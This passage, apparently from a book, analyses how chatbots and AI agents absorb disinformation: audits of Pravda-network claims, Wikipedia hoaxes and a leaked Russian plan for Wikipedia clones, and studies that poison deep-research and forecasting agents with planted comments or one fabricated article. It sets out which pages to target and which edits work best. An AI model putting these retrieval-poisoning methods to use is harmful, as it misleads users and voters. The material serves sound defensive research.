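NewsGuard's figures for Claude suggest the opposite. In a May 2025 audit of Pravda claims, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers, even though some of the prompts were malign. In April 2026 it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. One of the falsehoods was the invented Le Point story. Marchl and colleagues concluded that Claude had become more vulnerable, but with only 20 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the April rate runs from about 3 to 38 per cent, so the change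 could easily be chance. In the July test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded, which suggests that its sources were part of the problem.

The newest audit has by far the worst results. In October 2026 GDI reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large had repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and counted contested claims as well as false ones, so the figure does not estimate how often the models are wrong about Russia in general. It does suggest that models that handle famous falsehoods well can still do badly on topics with so little coverage.

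Language may also matter. NPR and Alyukov et al. tested only in English, which has relatively many fact-checks. ISD found little difference between the five languages it tested, but all five are major European languages with large news industries. The network also publishes in many smaller languages, where a single copied article may compete with far fewer others.

All these audits recorded what chatbots answered, not what anyone then believed. The testers also wrote the questions. Google told NPR that such queries are "rare" and do not represent normal use, but it gave no figures. Alyukov and colleagues have asked AI companies to release aggregated data on real conversations, which could show how many people ask questions narrow enough to bring up a Pravda page.

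## Wikipedia edits and the Russian plan for copies of Wikipedia

AI companies can tell a chatbot to ignore the Pravda network's websites, but few would do the same with Wikipedia, which journalists and chatbots both use for background. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. In March 2009 a student in Dublin added an invented quotation to one of them, and newspapers in several countries printed it.

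### The Maurice Jarre quotation

Maurice Jarre, a French composer who had won three Oscars, died on 28 March 2009. Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, then added an invented quote from Jarre about life as "one long soundtrack" to the composer's Wikipedia article. He wanted to see whether journalists were copying from the internet without checking. He posted the quote late at night, expecting journalists to look in the morning, according to The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries*.

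Fitzgerald gave no source, so Wikipedia's volunteers removed the quotation three times within minutes or hours, AP reported. He kept putting it back, and one version stayed up for more than 24 hours. The Guardian acknowledged in a correction, reprinted by Columbia Journalism Review, that it had opened and closed its obituary with his words. The Independent, BBC Music Magazine's website and newspapers in India and Australia also used them.

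No newspaper noticed for a month, so Fitzgerald emailed the outlets. The Guardian published a correction, while others changed their obituaries without explanation or left the quotation in. Fitzgerald had taken care not to misrepresent Jarre's life, which probably helped the quotation survive because readers had nothing to object to.

Wikipedia's spokesman, Jay Walsh, told AP that people who see a quotation on Wikipedia should also find it in another source. But after the Guardian published its obituary on 31 March, anyone who checked could have found this quotation there.

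### When a newspaper and Wikipedia cite each other

In circular reporting, a claim seems to have several independent sources, but they all got it from the same place. Wikipedia is especially prone to this because its contributors rely on newspapers and many journalists rely on Wikipedia.

Fitzgerald's quotation went only from Wikipedia to the newspapers, but a month earlier, a false name in Germany had gone from Wikipedia to the press and back. The new economics minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, had ten forenames, and a prankster added an eleventh, "Wilhelm", to his Wikipedia article. Several news outlets printed it. A volunteer corrected the article, but someone restored the false name and cited one of the press stories as the source, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009).

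Spiegel Online was among the outlets that printed the false name. The Local reported that it had received the correct name from the news agency DPA, but that its writer had checked only Wikipedia.

Wikipedia records the time of every edit, so a careful editor can often detect the loop. If "Wilhelm" was in the article before the newspaper printed it, the newspaper may have copied it and shouldn't count as a second source. A chatbot usually receives the current text of a page without the edit history, so it could treat Wikipedia and the newspaper as two sources that agree.

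### Links to the Pravda network

Adversaries can also influence Wikipedia without editing it, by publishing pages that volunteers then cite. In their March 2025 study, DFRLab and CheckFirst searched Wikipedia through its programming interface and found 1,907 links to 162 sites in the Pravda network, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Contributors had been adding these links much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

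The Russian edition had 922 links and the Ukrainian edition had 580, together nearly four-fifths of the total. The English edition had 133, French and Bashkir (a minority language in Russia) had 28 each, Chinese and Tatar 25 each, German 19 and Polish 17. The German edition passed three million articles that month, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), so very few of its readers would have come across one of those 19 links.

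Wikipedia articles linked most often to crimea-news.com, the network's earliest version. As with chatbots' answers, a link to the network doesn't mean the article is false. Many of the Ukrainian articles documented Russian military losses. A volunteer recording a Russian officer's death may have cited a pro-Russian site because it had reported the death, and such a citation would do little to help the Kremlin.

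DFRLab also found Pravda links in biographies of the same people across several language editions of Wikipedia, and took this as a sign of coordination. However, volunteers often translate articles from one edition to another and keep the footnotes, which would produce the same overlap. The study did not identify who added the links or report whether editors later removed them. Researchers could still check both in the public edit histories.

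Even links added to Wikipedia in good faith can let Pravda content get past a block on the network's sites. A chatbot that ignores those sites may still read a Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article and cite Wikipedia as the source. How often that happens depends partly on how often AI agents retrieve wiki pages, which the next chapter discusses.

### How volunteers protect Wikipedia

Volunteers monitor lists of recent changes and can undo a bad edit in a few seconds. Automated programs undo the most obvious vandalism. If the bad edits continue, a volunteer administrator can protect the page so that only established users can change it. Protection would probably have stopped Fitzgerald after his second or third attempt.

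Editors also keep lists of unreliable sources. They can blacklist the web addresses of the worst ones, and the software then refuses any edit that links to them. A blacklist has the same weaknesses as a block on Pravda sites in a chatbot.

These safeguards work best on pages that many people watch. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that its most popular articles are comprehensive but second-tier ones don't consistently get close attention. An adversary might therefore have more success editing the article on a regional court than the one on Vladimir Putin. Someone who only wants to influence an AI model could also time an edit so that it is live when a developer copies the site, as the chapter on training data explains.

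Wikipedia may also run short of volunteers. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) reports that human visits to Wikipedia are declining, partly because people use AI and social media instead, and that the share of users aged 18 to 24 has fallen significantly. People usually read Wikipedia before they start editing it, so fewer readers today may mean fewer people to revert bad edits in ten years.

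These defences also depend on honest administrators. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020, according to a 2021 assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and called the Jasenovac concentration camp a labour camp. When other contributors tried to correct the articles, the administrators reverted the changes and blocked some of those contributors.

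Croatian newspapers reported the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site. The group still kept control for about seven more years, partly because each language edition largely governs itself. The administrators seem to have acted on their own convictions, not for a foreign state. But a state could copy their method, and in a small edition it might need only a few patient people who could get elected as administrators.

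### The Social Design Agency leak

Copying Wikipedia is much quicker than taking over one of its editions, because its licence lets anyone reuse the text and the owner of a copy doesn't have to argue with volunteer editors. In 2026, leaked documents showed that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that runs influence campaigns for the Russian government, was planning copies for readers in Germany and Armenia.

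Hackers had broken into the agency's network and put files online, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). The Fact Investigation Platform (FIP), an Armenian fact-checking outlet, was the first to report on them, in May. Baker and Bengani then examined 73 files for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026). The files dated from May 2023 to April 2026 and included project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

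The leak is probably genuine. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, reached that conclusion from the content and the circumstances, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. Media.am agreed, but warned that the hackers could have mixed in some forgeries. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) also point out in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that many of the files have no clear author, so some may have come from officials in Russia's presidential administration rather than the agency.

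### What the agency promised

A file called "Projects 2026", available in English translation on the Khodorkovsky blog, lists eight projects. Two are "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia. The agency planned to edit 100 articles a month for each. It reported that the German database already held more than 200,000 pages and the Armenian one more than 50,000.

At that rate, the agency's staff would edit 1,200 German articles a year, or 0.6 per cent of the database. The rest would presumably be ordinary Wikipedia text, which would make the site look trustworthy to anyone who checked a few pages. The International Burke Institute's copied scholarship could have much the same effect on its visitors.

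Under a separate Armenian proposal, dated 14 April 2026, staff would identify the most-read articles and insert links and blocks of text that supported Russia's position. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. Media.am adds that the agency planned to insert sections about politicians into general articles, such as those on Yerevan and the judicial system. Someone reading about the city would then come across the propaganda without searching for a politician.

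The copies were supposed to rank above the real Wikipedia in Google. This would be difficult, because search engines are designed to avoid showing several copies of the same page and usually show the original. The agency planned to promote edited articles through "behavioural factors", a term that in Russian search marketing usually means clicks and time spent on a page, both of which bots can fake.

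One of the plan's targets is "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with a monthly figure of 500. The agency put "training" in quotation marks, and an outside contractor can't train ChatGPT. The 500 can't all be newly edited articles, since the plan provides for only 100 of those. The agency may have meant that staff would show the articles to chatbots in 500 conversations a month. That would change the answers in those conversations, but not what other users saw unless the developer later used the conversations for training. Even then, they would be a tiny part of the training data.

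Some press coverage made the plan sound larger than it was. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* describes a goal of more than 50,000 clone websites, but the plan was for 50,000 pages on one clone website. Osna.fm reported that staff would edit 500 articles a month, but in the plan that figure is for "training".

### What reporters could confirm

The agency wrote many of these documents for the officials who approved its funding, so it had a reason to exaggerate. In one report, it credited a false story about President Zelensky buying flats in Dubai with 86 million views, of which 10 million came from 19 of the project's own contractors. The agency's figures for the copies of Wikipedia also need outside evidence, and Baker and Bengani found some.

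| Part of the operation | What the files claim or promise | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Websites in the agency's content management system | Screenshots show 42 sites | Baker and Bengani confirmed that the 42 existed, almost all at one Russian internet address |
| German copy of Wikipedia | More than 200,000 pages in a database | The plan gives no website name, and Baker and Bengani did not identify a site |
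| Armenian copy of Wikipedia | More than 50,000 pages in a database; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, which their hosting provider suspended on 9 June |
| Think tank | English site already launched; German, French and Spanish to follow | An English site with unsigned articles, registered on 30 March 2026 |

The evidence for the 42 websites is strong because Baker and Bengani used historical records of internet addresses, which would be hard to forge. It proves that the sites existed, but not that anyone read them. The sites were not 42 copies of Wikipedia.

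The three Armenian sites had appeared in January at the same internet address, with pages about Armenia copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia. One of them, spyurk.cyou, had an article on the Armenian diaspora that left out the original's references to the end of the Soviet Union. Baker and Bengani's evidence that the sites belonged to the agency is circumstantial. The April proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted spyurk.cyou had an office there.

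News sites run by the Russian company SNG-Media provide another connection. They credited pictures to spyurk.cyou, even though the same pictures were available from Wikipedia, the photo agency Shutterstock or social media. In the CheckFirst report *Noise Without Effect*, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) found company records that list SNG-Media, the SDA and its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, as shareholders in the same organisation. SNG-Media's websites had also moved to an internet address that hosted an older SDA site.

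The hosting provider suspended the three sites two days after Armenia's parliamentary election and did not explain why, so the sites were online for the whole campaign. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the agency wanted to discredit, won decisively. Baker and Bengani did not report how many people had visited the sites or whether any chatbot had cited them. On the public evidence, the copies reached the entry stage. The picture credits are the only sign that other outlets used them, and those outlets were probably under the same control.

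### Think tanks to cite

The agency also planned to create sources for the encyclopedia to cite. "Projects 2026" calls for a think tank with sites in four languages. Each site would publish 50 texts a month that rework or summarise reports from respected institutes, along with six original articles and two reports. An English site, the World Center for Strategic Studies, was online by the time reporters saw the files. One of its main articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. Baker and Bengani found that the original paper had not reached that conclusion.

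Baker and Bengani's description of the German project matches "Projects 2026", and they date the document to 15 January. If it is the same file, the agency's report that its English site had launched came more than two months before anyone registered the World Center's address. The site may have moved, or the agency may have reported the launch before it happened.

Other files contain prices for research centres abroad. According to JAMnews's summary of FIP's report, a centre in Israel would cost 1.5 million roubles a month to run, and distributing its content and paying influencers would cost another 3 million, twice as much.

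Russia has already got citations to one front organisation, the Moscow-based Strategic Culture Foundation, into the real Wikipedia. The United States imposed sanctions on the foundation in 2021 for spreading false information with Russian intelligence agencies. Reports the following year found that Wikipedia pages in several languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, cited it.

Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that the agency wanted to flood search engines with material that "cross-references" itself. Circular reporting in the zu Guttenberg case depended on a prankster, careless journalists and a volunteer who trusted the press. The agency would own the encyclopedia, the news sites and the think tank, so it could have them cite one another without needing to fool a journalist or volunteer editor.

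### Whether the copies could last

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that a copy could succeed without many editors. He told Bloomberg that such copies, known as forks, can start from a snapshot of Wikipedia but can't keep it up to date. The German figures support his view, since about 37,000 volunteers work on the German Wikipedia in an average month and the agency planned to edit 100 articles.

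Ruwiki shows that a copy can survive with enough backing. This openly Russian encyclopedia began in 2023 as a copy of Wikipedia and has since expanded into other languages spoken in Russia. Its editors changed the articles that mattered to the Kremlin. Ruwiki now describes the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, as a "provocation" and has dropped the passages about Yevgeny Prigozhin recruiting prisoners to fight.

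IBTimes UK's *The Blue Footnote Illusion* (2026), which reads more like promotion than reporting, presents Ruwiki as a closed, editor-checked source that could make chatbots' answers easier to verify. A chatbot that relied on Ruwiki could give a working link for every claim, but its link for Bucha would lead to a false account that an editor had checked.

Rogers was talking about long-term success, which the Armenian project may not have needed. A copy made for an election only has to stay reasonably current until people vote, and most articles about a country's history or geography don't go out of date in six months. A copy also doesn't need a community of editors for chatbots to use it, as long as their search finds the page.

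Sedova was more worried about smaller languages. She thought English-language chatbots might be able to protect themselves, but that AI companies may not have enough specialists in other languages to keep manipulative sources out of the training data. But the three sites found by Bloomberg had copied Russian pages, so they provide little evidence about smaller languages.

A related operation did publish in Armenian on a large scale. Marinier and Châtelet found 56 false news sites aimed at Armenia, which they attribute to a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. The sites published 37,370 articles between November 2025 and late May 2026, but about 95 per cent were duplicates. In mid-May, 55 of the sites carried the same attack on Pashinyan by r-FBI, the fake human rights organisation whose claims Demos tested on chatbots.

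The operators had used language models to rewrite articles in Armenian, apparently without reading the results. Six sites published a model-generated request for text to rephrase. Eight sites carried a total of 208 copies of an article about people being unable to open 168.am, a genuine Armenian news site. DFRLab found in August 2026 that Armenian media had been resilient to Russian content before the election, but this finding did not cover the chatbots that Armenian voters may also have consulted.

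## One planted comment in the sources of deep-research agents

The Social Design Agency planned whole copies of Wikipedia to influence chatbots, but a single comment on a page that AI systems already read may be enough. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended putting glue on pizza because of an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. That was an accident, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how often someone could deliberately mislead deep-research agents this way.

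### The same few pages

An agent breaks the user's question into its own searches and words them differently from one run to the next, so a page written to match one search might not be found. An attacker could instead add to a page that many searches return. Zhang and colleagues found that differently worded questions on one topic keep returning the same few pages, including some that anyone can add to.

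The researchers used 176 questions in 11 clusters, on topics including cancelling a Comcast internet contract, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and which cryptocurrency to buy. A language model wrote most of the questions by rewording a few originals. The researchers gave the questions to three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all searched Google and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the reports.

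User-generated platforms supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages that the systems retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The researchers called a page recurring if a system retrieved it for at least two questions in a cluster. STORM had 163 recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. About two-thirds of Co-STORM's recurring pages also recurred for STORM, so one comment could reach users of both systems.

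In these tests, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together made up less than 2 per cent of the pages each system retrieved. The choice of topics probably explains Wikipedia's small share, since someone asking about the history of Crimea is more likely to get a Wikipedia article than someone looking for a brunch restaurant.

### A simulation instead of real comments

Earlier experiments such as PoisonedRAG, which the next chapter describes, assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection an AI system searches. Anyone can do this by posting on Reddit, but Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to post false recommendations where real people might read them. So they instead built a simulation, GEOSTORM, that intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. If the results included a page the researchers had chosen, GEOSTORM added a short passage promoting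 an invented business or product; otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

In the main experiment, the agents received only snippets, the 25 or so words that a search engine shows under each link. All three systems normally get only snippets from Reddit, because it blocks them from downloading its pages. The researchers added about 13 words to the Reddit snippet. In one test, they used those words to recommend Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

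GEOSTORM made one step of the simulation easier than it would be in practice by putting the false sentence in the search snippet every time. A real search engine selects which words from a page to show, and it may never show a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. It also can't show the comment until it has revisited the page, and by then a moderator may have deleted it.

A second experiment avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads. In the runs where an agent retrieved the planted text, that text made up about 0.5 to 4 per cent of everything retrieved, yet 30 to 53 per cent of the reports named the invented product. Reports named the product about as often as they did with a single altered snippet, but the attacker had to write ten times as much text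 and plant it on three pages instead of one.

### How many reports named the invented product

Zhang and colleagues measured two probabilities. Exposure is the chance that an agent retrieves the altered page, which corresponds to the pickup stage. A mention means that the finished report names the invented product, which they treated as the attacker's main goal and which roughly corresponds to acceptance. No report named the product without exposure, so:

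Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6 per cent of runs and named the product in 50.6 per cent of those, so about 31 per cent of all its reports named the product (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307).

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Exposure, one altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
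| Mention given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention in all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention in all reports when every page from one forum was altered | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

The range of 38 to 51 per cent in the paper's abstract covers only runs in which the agent had retrieved the planted text, though the abstract gives it as a share of all generated reports. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37 per cent.

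Co-STORM was the easiest to deceive once it had retrieved the planted text, because it added every snippet to its notes. STORM still named the invented products more often overall, because it retrieved more than twice as many pages as Co-STORM and so came across the planted text more often. OmniThink kept only the passages most similar to the section it was writing, which excluded some of the planted text.

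The exposure rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose their target pages after watching the agents' searches, which an outsider would have to guess from ordinary Google results. They also gave the model that wrote each passage four-fifths of the questions in the cluster and did not report separate results for the remaining fifth. The tests therefore only partly support their claim that an attacker doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the question.

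### Roadside assistance, cryptocurrency and peptides

The results varied by topic. After exposure, the three systems named an invented roadside assistance company in 45 to 100 per cent of reports on alternatives to the American motoring association AAA, but named an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30 per cent of reports on that topic. Whenever Co-STORM retrieved the altered page for a cryptocurrency question, it cited the page, but it named the coin in only 30 per cent of those reports, and STORM never named the coin.

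Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside company blends into the discussion, while the model treats an unknown coin more sceptically. That is a guess, and how well the product fits the question may matter just as much. Invented products also did badly when the user asked which of two named vacuum cleaners was better. Co-STORM and STORM mentioned them in only 14 and 18 per cent of exposed reports, respectively. Suspicion of a scam probably doesn't explain this result, but the fact that the user hadn't asked for a third option might. Each cluster had only 11 to 33 questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

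Exposure also depended on the topic. The altered pages almost never came up for questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight, probably because health authorities and other professional sites filled the search results.

The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about more obscure substances. Many were peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take to build muscle or slow ageing, often with little evidence that they work. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved it for 99 questions (21.5 per cent) and named the compound in 46 reports (10 per cent). When Co-STORM retrieved the text, it named the compound 46.5 per cent of the time, close to its rate on the original topics. The overall rate was lower than on those topics almost entirely because Co-STORM retrieved the planted text less often.

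A model rewrote these questions from Reddit posts, so searches for them were more likely to return Reddit pages than searches for most health questions. But the original posts came from real people asking about substances on which reliable information is scarce. A seller could use the same method to promote a real product that is untested or unsafe.

### Commercial agents and newer models

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and current models are far more capable. The researchers also chose topics where people often consult forums and manipulation could do harm, so their rates don't apply to questions in general.

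The researchers couldn't intercept commercial agents' searches, so they put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and counted the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of Gemini's 5,157 citations but only 0.4 per cent (three) of OpenAI's 748.

The researchers concluded that Gemini is potentially vulnerable. It relies on some pages repeatedly, including one video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service that it cited 19 times, but its citations don't show whether it would repeat a sentence that no other source supports. About a third of its citations to user-generated content were to YouTube, where a stranger can comment on a video but can't change its title or description. OpenAI's low figure is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

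Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, provide better evidence on newer models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 saved copies of web pages and asked for ranked recommendations. Another model had up to 20 attempts, with feedback after each, to edit one of the pages so that a chosen business ranked first. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again about 80 per cent of the time in fresh sessions. Ready-made lists and plain claims about the business's ranking generally worked better than commands addressed to the model making the recommendations.

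The businesses were real and the pages already mentioned them, so the models had less reason to be suspicious than with an invented restaurant. The models also received the edited page every time, so the experiment measured only the second factor in the formula. But it suggests newer models can still give too much weight to one self-serving page.

### Three defences

The simplest defence Zhang and colleagues tested was to block user-generated sites. They ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with eight platforms removed from its search results. Removing them would stop any attack that depends on those platforms. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it used about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5. Its reports were slightly shorter, and their average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

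The losses from blocking are tiny, although the abstract says that it "degrades the quality of generated reports". The researchers argue that their measures miss much of what forums contribute, such as first-hand experience. This is plausible, because a language model scored the reports and may have rewarded good writing whether or not the advice came from someone who had eaten at the restaurant. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that blocking would harm most reports. The bigger problem, as with blocking the Pravda network, is that an attacker can move to a site that isn't on the list.

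The second defence was to screen text before the agent used it. The researchers tested methods based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Some older attacks used garbled words, which have high perplexity. The planted recommendations were fluent and slightly more predictable than genuine comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would discard real users' comments and keep the attacker's. Even with the filter reversed to remove low-perplexity text, the best method scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

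A language model could instead check each snippet. The researchers calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 per cent if it checked only user-generated pages, and by 33 to 61 per cent if it checked everything. They didn't report how many planted passages the model would catch. They also didn't measure how much either kind of screening would lower the quality of the reports, though any false alarm would remove a legitimate comment.

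The third defence, looking for signs of manipulation in the finished report, did not work. The researchers compared each successful attack with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than pairs of clean reports from the same cluster. This comparison favoured the attack because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions, and two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But a report that adds one false restaurant to a list of real ones will still look much like the original, and a user would not normally have a clean copy to compare it with. The researchers did not measure any loss of quality from this defence.

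None of these defences checked whether Sol Azteca exists. An agent could look for the restaurant's address, menu or food-safety record before recommending it, which would take a few more searches. This would help less with real products, such as a peptide whose seller has a professional website and has planted praise on several forums.

### Marketing written for chatbots

Generative engine optimisation, also called answer engine optimisation (AEO), means writing content so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it. It adapts search engine optimisation, an industry that Zhang and colleagues put at more than $80 billion a year. Much of this writing can be honest, as when a hotel lists its facilities in clear text. Studies have found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether an AI answer uses a source. But the advantage may not last. Caville and colleagues cite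 research in which one company's gains could shrink when its competitors also optimised their content.

Some companies go further and pose as customers. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum with roughly 830,000 members, restricted new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reported that the moderators said companies were using the forum for answer engine optimization (AEO). Members can still discuss the subjects in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). Moderators therefore have fewer places to watch, but members with honest questions no longer get a separate discussion.

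The restriction was probably not a response to the early publicity for the paper, although Zhang and colleagues present it as one. The news site 404 Media covered the ban about a week before it covered the research, and in their quoted explanation the moderators described what they had seen on their own forum.

404 Media's later article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, described a thread that a moderator believed the makers of a dose-tracking app had planted. Someone posted screenshots from the app while asking for advice about cholesterol. After others commented, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. The moderator deleted the thread. A short comment that only names a product would be much harder to spot, and Zhang told the site that moderators can't forbid people from recommending good restaurants.

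Reddit has a financial interest in staying credible because Google and OpenAI both have deals to use its content. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit's efforts against this kind of marketing. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit's AI tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20 per cent and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Those figures cover all kinds of spam, so they don't show how much was meant for chatbots or how much got through.

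Political falsehoods can get into AI answers in a similar way. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that groups trying to mislead AI systems once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say Donald Trump had died of rabies. A Reddit community devoted to the subject gained 46,000 followers in about seven months.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested commercial chatbots by publishing a false article on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, placed him first, and cited an invented championship in South Dakota as evidence. The article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

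Germain used real search engines and finished products, so his test is stronger evidence than the simulation that an outsider can get a claim through the first three stages. But it is a single case on an unusually easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that almost nobody searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so he had little competition. He had created the data void himself. Blocking forums would not have helped, because he published the page on his personal site.

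Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried and failed to take the title with her own article. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that his BBC article and other coverage had strengthened his position in search results, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. In the same interview, the presenter searched Google for another of Germain's inventions, traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops, and AI Overviews described two officers who don't exist.

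Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May, Google updated its spam policies to state that they also cover AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google said this only clarified rules it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Under the policies, Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from search results. That penalty is reasonable for a company's own website, but using it against a planted comment could also hide the honest advice in the same thread. In October, Google extended its guidance for sites that host users' content to cover tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance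 To Specify Tools & More*.

Some evidence suggests that Google's answers have improved. Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped Germain off about the problem, examined 100 queries about business software. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports her finding that when an AI answer cited a page on which a company had ranked its own product first, Google left that company out of its recommendation 83 per cent of the time. Google was therefore still citing these pages but usually not repeating their main claim. Ray advises companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

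Her result may not extend to claims like Germain's. A company that sells accounting software has rivals with their own pages, which Google can compare, but almost nobody else had written about Germain's subject. Repeating his question now would be a poor test, because a chatbot can find plenty of articles explaining the hoax. A fair test would require publishing a new false claim about an equally obscure subject on the live web, which Zhang and colleagues refused to do.

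## One fabricated news article in the evidence of forecasting systems

Some AI systems search the news and then estimate how likely an event is, or how far a share price will move. In one experiment, such a system searched an archive of real news from June 2026 and forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4 per cent over five days. The researchers then added one invented article reporting that the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. The system found the article through its own search and forecast a fall of 2.4 per cent instead.

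In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran thousands of tests like this one. Their attacker knows the question and publishes one article, but can't access the forecasting system or see what it searches for.

### What PoisonedRAG's attacker had to know

Earlier attacks of this kind required attackers to write more text and sometimes to know more. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. They wrote five false texts per question and added them to a collection of about 2.7 million genuine ones. In one version of the attack, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

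The search had to find each false text when someone asked the question (pickup), and the model had to give the wrong answer after reading it (acceptance). Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each condition.

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker always had to know the question in advance. The "white-box" version also required knowing the internal settings of the search component, but the "black-box" version, which reached 97 per cent, did not. Zhang and Stadie describe PoisonedRAG and its successors as assuming access to the search component, which overlooks the black-box version. Zhang and Stadie's attacker also needs to know the question, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, publish their questions.

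*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used only one false text per question and produced the wrong answer in 61 to 91 per cent of cases. However, its highest rates came from a collection of at most 127 genuine passages and 100 added false ones, so the search was almost certain to find the false ones.

### The archives and the two tests

Zhang and Stadie collected genuine news from nine two-week periods in 2026 and split it into 220-word passages, which gave them 2,867 to 4,521 passages per period. They removed passages that revealed what happened next, then froze the archives so that every system searched the same news.

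The attack targeted 183 questions about share prices, such as a stock's return over the next one or five days or the gap between two stocks' returns. It also targeted 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The yes-or-no questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts against real outcomes.

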